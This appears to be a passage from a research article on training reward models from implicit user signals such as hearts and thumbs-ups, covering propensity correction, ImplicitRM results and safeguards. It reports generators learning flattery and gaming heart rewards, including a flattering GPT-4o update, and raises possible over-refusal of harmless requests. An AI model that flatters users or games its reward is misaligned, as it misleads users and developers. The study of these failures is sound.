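The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities are the true ones, but nothing in the losses ensures this. Suppose the heads start with a satisfaction rate of 10% and a propensity of 40%, which also predict a copy rate of 4%. An uncopied reply then has $a$ = 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%, and the average of $a$ is 4% + 6% = 10%. This equals the satisfaction rate the heads started with, so training does not correct the false estimate.

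The two losses are also symmetric in $p$ and $t$, so they don't specify which head should learn satisfaction. If the heads began with identical weights, they would stay identical and each would learn the square root of the copy rate. That is 20% for chat replies and 55% for factual answers, the same wrong order as in the raw data. In practice the heads start from different random weights. These weights and the networks' own tendencies influence how the copy rate is divided between the heads. Bekker and colleagues say the propensity must be restricted to fewer features, but this design doesn't do that because both heads read the same hidden state.

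### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

The experiments simulated user signals from three public datasets with explicit labels, rather than using real copies, clicks or thumbs-ups. The researchers split the labels into satisfied and dissatisfied at the median and simulated which outputs received a signal. They then compared each method's predictions with the original labels. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

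| Dataset | Missing signals treated as dissatisfaction | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM also had the lowest root-mean-square error on all three datasets. By mean absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less, another method beat it on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A version of ordinary inverse propensity weighting that treated missing signals as dissatisfaction had an $R^2$ of 0.055 on HelpSteer, worse than no correction.

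The simulation left out the problem in the worked example, because the chance of acting depended only on whether the label was positive or negative, not on the task or the wording. Every satisfied user was therefore equally likely to leave a signal, and with enough data the raw signals would have put the outputs in the right order. The uncorrected method would still have a low $R^2$, because its predictions are all too low. If one satisfied user in five leaves a signal, the method predicts 20% satisfaction for an output that satisfies everyone. Much of ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected method may come from raising these predictions to the right level, which doesn't matter when a developer ranks answers to one prompt.

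In a more relevant test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for 20 steps against reward models learned from the simulated safety signals. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a language model judged 83.8% of the generator's responses safe after training with the uncorrected reward model, 92.6% with ImplicitRM and 90.6% with the best alternative. ImplicitRM also came first on two other safety tests and with a second generator. The judge counted refusals as safe, so these results don't show whether the generators also began to refuse harmless requests.

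ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected method was largest when signals were rare. On UltraFeedback, its lead in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users left a signal, and 0.10 when 90% did. But even 10% is far above the rate at which users leave hearts. The method also assumes that every signal is sincere, which the researchers list as a limitation because real users misclick.

ImplicitRM is a promising way to train on positive signals alone. It is still unclear whether it can separate users' satisfaction from their propensity to give feedback when tone or task affects both. Testing this would require real signals and an independent measure of satisfaction.

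### Randomised exposure

An experiment can supply information that a log lacks. In search, the developer randomly swaps some results between positions to create the links missing from the graph. Chen and colleagues showed how to choose a small number of swaps, favouring items and positions that get many clicks because their click rates are quicker to measure.

A chatbot's developer could randomise when it asks users for a rating, so that some requests come mid-conversation. Similar answers would then have ratings from different moments, which would help separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the timing. Such experiments need many messages when the signal is rare. If users give hearts to 0.1% of messages, the developer would need nearly 400 hearts, and so nearly 400,000 messages, under each condition to measure that rate to within a tenth of its value.

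Randomly assigning users to two generators, as in an ordinary A/B test, ensures that neither generator gets the friendlier users or the easier prompts, but it doesn't correct for differences in how often satisfied users click. If one generator is warmer, its satisfied users may click more often, and the extra clicks will look like extra satisfaction.

The published evidence for randomised exposure comes from ranked lists of documents, not chatbots. A random swap also can't separate the effect of an answer's tone from that of its content, because making a terse answer warmer produces a different answer.

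### Filtering, and adding comparisons where the bias is known

Most developers look for features that the reward model overvalues and change the data, rather than estimating propensities. One example is the filter on length and emoji count for Meta's AI characters. Emoji use later rose anyway, and Nie and colleagues report no experiment comparing results with and without the filter. They also checked the generator's style after each stage of training to find which stage had introduced a habit.

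They have clearer results for repairs aimed at one fault. They used a program to remove overused phrases and fix broken formatting in the training data and prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. Their reward model had also favoured English answers to users who wrote in Hindi. To correct this, the team collected extra comparisons and added examples of the failure to the generator's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the comparisons contributed.

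The same approach could work for user signals. Matching answers with and without a thumbs-up on length, task and position in the conversation would prevent the reward model from using those features as shortcuts. Like the filter on length, matching would discard some real differences in quality.

### Mixing rewards or setting a minimum

A developer can also leave the bias in place and limit the signal's influence. In the heart experiment, giving the heart reward a smaller weight preserved more helpfulness but did not reduce unsafe answers. Han and colleagues found that the heart reward generally rose with the helpfulness reward but tended to conflict with the safety reward.

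Each reward in the mixture had its own prompts, so only the heart model scored answers to the heart prompts. Training for helpfulness could restrain the generator there only through what it had learned on other prompts. This may be one reason the generator could say goodbye to a user who had just greeted it.

They proposed, but did not test, a minimum helpfulness score, which would apply both standards to the same answer. Suppose a farewell in reply to a greeting has a helpfulness score of −0.5 and a predicted-heart score of 4, while an ordinary greeting has a helpfulness score of 1 and a predicted-heart score of 0. If helpfulness is weighted at 0.7 and hearts at 0.3, the farewell gets −0.35 + 1.2 = 0.85 and scores higher than the greeting, which gets 0.7. With a minimum helpfulness of 0, the farewell loses its heart reward and falls to −0.35. The minimum only stops faults that the helpfulness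 model penalises. If that model also rewards flattery, flattering answers will pass.

### Using signals to select and check

Meta's character team used its models of user signals only to help select training examples. The generator can't search for new ways to exploit the score during selection, but repeating the selection with each new version could still slowly build up a bias.

User signals can also help developers decide whether to release a model. The heart model's average scores tracked how often live users gave hearts across ten versions, so Han and colleagues suggest blocking any version predicted to earn fewer hearts. They would use this test only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart model mainly measures positive tone. They add that some signals, including slow ones such as retention, are much harder to predict.

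A check is most useful when the generator hasn't been trained on the signal the check uses. OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on thumbs ratings, and the update then did well in A/B tests that counted those same ratings. Meta's character team had a partial safeguard. It trained generators with a reward model that scores one answer at a time, and also evaluated them with another that compares two answers. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B and were trained on preference data from the same collection, so they probably shared many errors.

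As its other safeguard, the team limited how often the reward model may prefer a new generator to its predecessor. Nie and colleagues treat an unusually high win rate as a warning sign of overfitting. They give the limit as 65% when discussing the failure of version 12, but as 70% when discussing user signals.

### When users sincerely prefer the worse answer

Propensity weighting can correct for who leaves a signal and when. With the right propensities, it recovers the share of all users who were satisfied. If a flattering answer satisfies 80% of users and an honest one 60%, a perfect correction gives those figures, and the reward model still learns to score the flattering answer higher.

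The same is true of justified refusals. Many users who didn't give one a heart probably disliked being refused, so the missing hearts accurately reflected their feelings. Meta's team relied instead on a separate safety reward trained on the judgements of expert annotators.

Dwell time has a similar limit. It is available for nearly everyone who reads an answer, so there is little missing data to correct for. But a long stay can mean interest or confusion, and reweighting the visits doesn't show which.

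To correct these errors, a developer needs information that the user didn't have or didn't use when reacting. This may come from a source or an expert for a factual claim, or from a test the user never ran for code. Advice is harder to check, because its quality may depend on what happens weeks later and on what the user wants from a chatbot. A developer could ask people in advance whether they want to hear that they are wrong, or ask them to rate the advice again once they know how it turned out. But later ratings have the original problem too, because only some users will return to give them, and those whose plans went badly may be more or less likely to do so.
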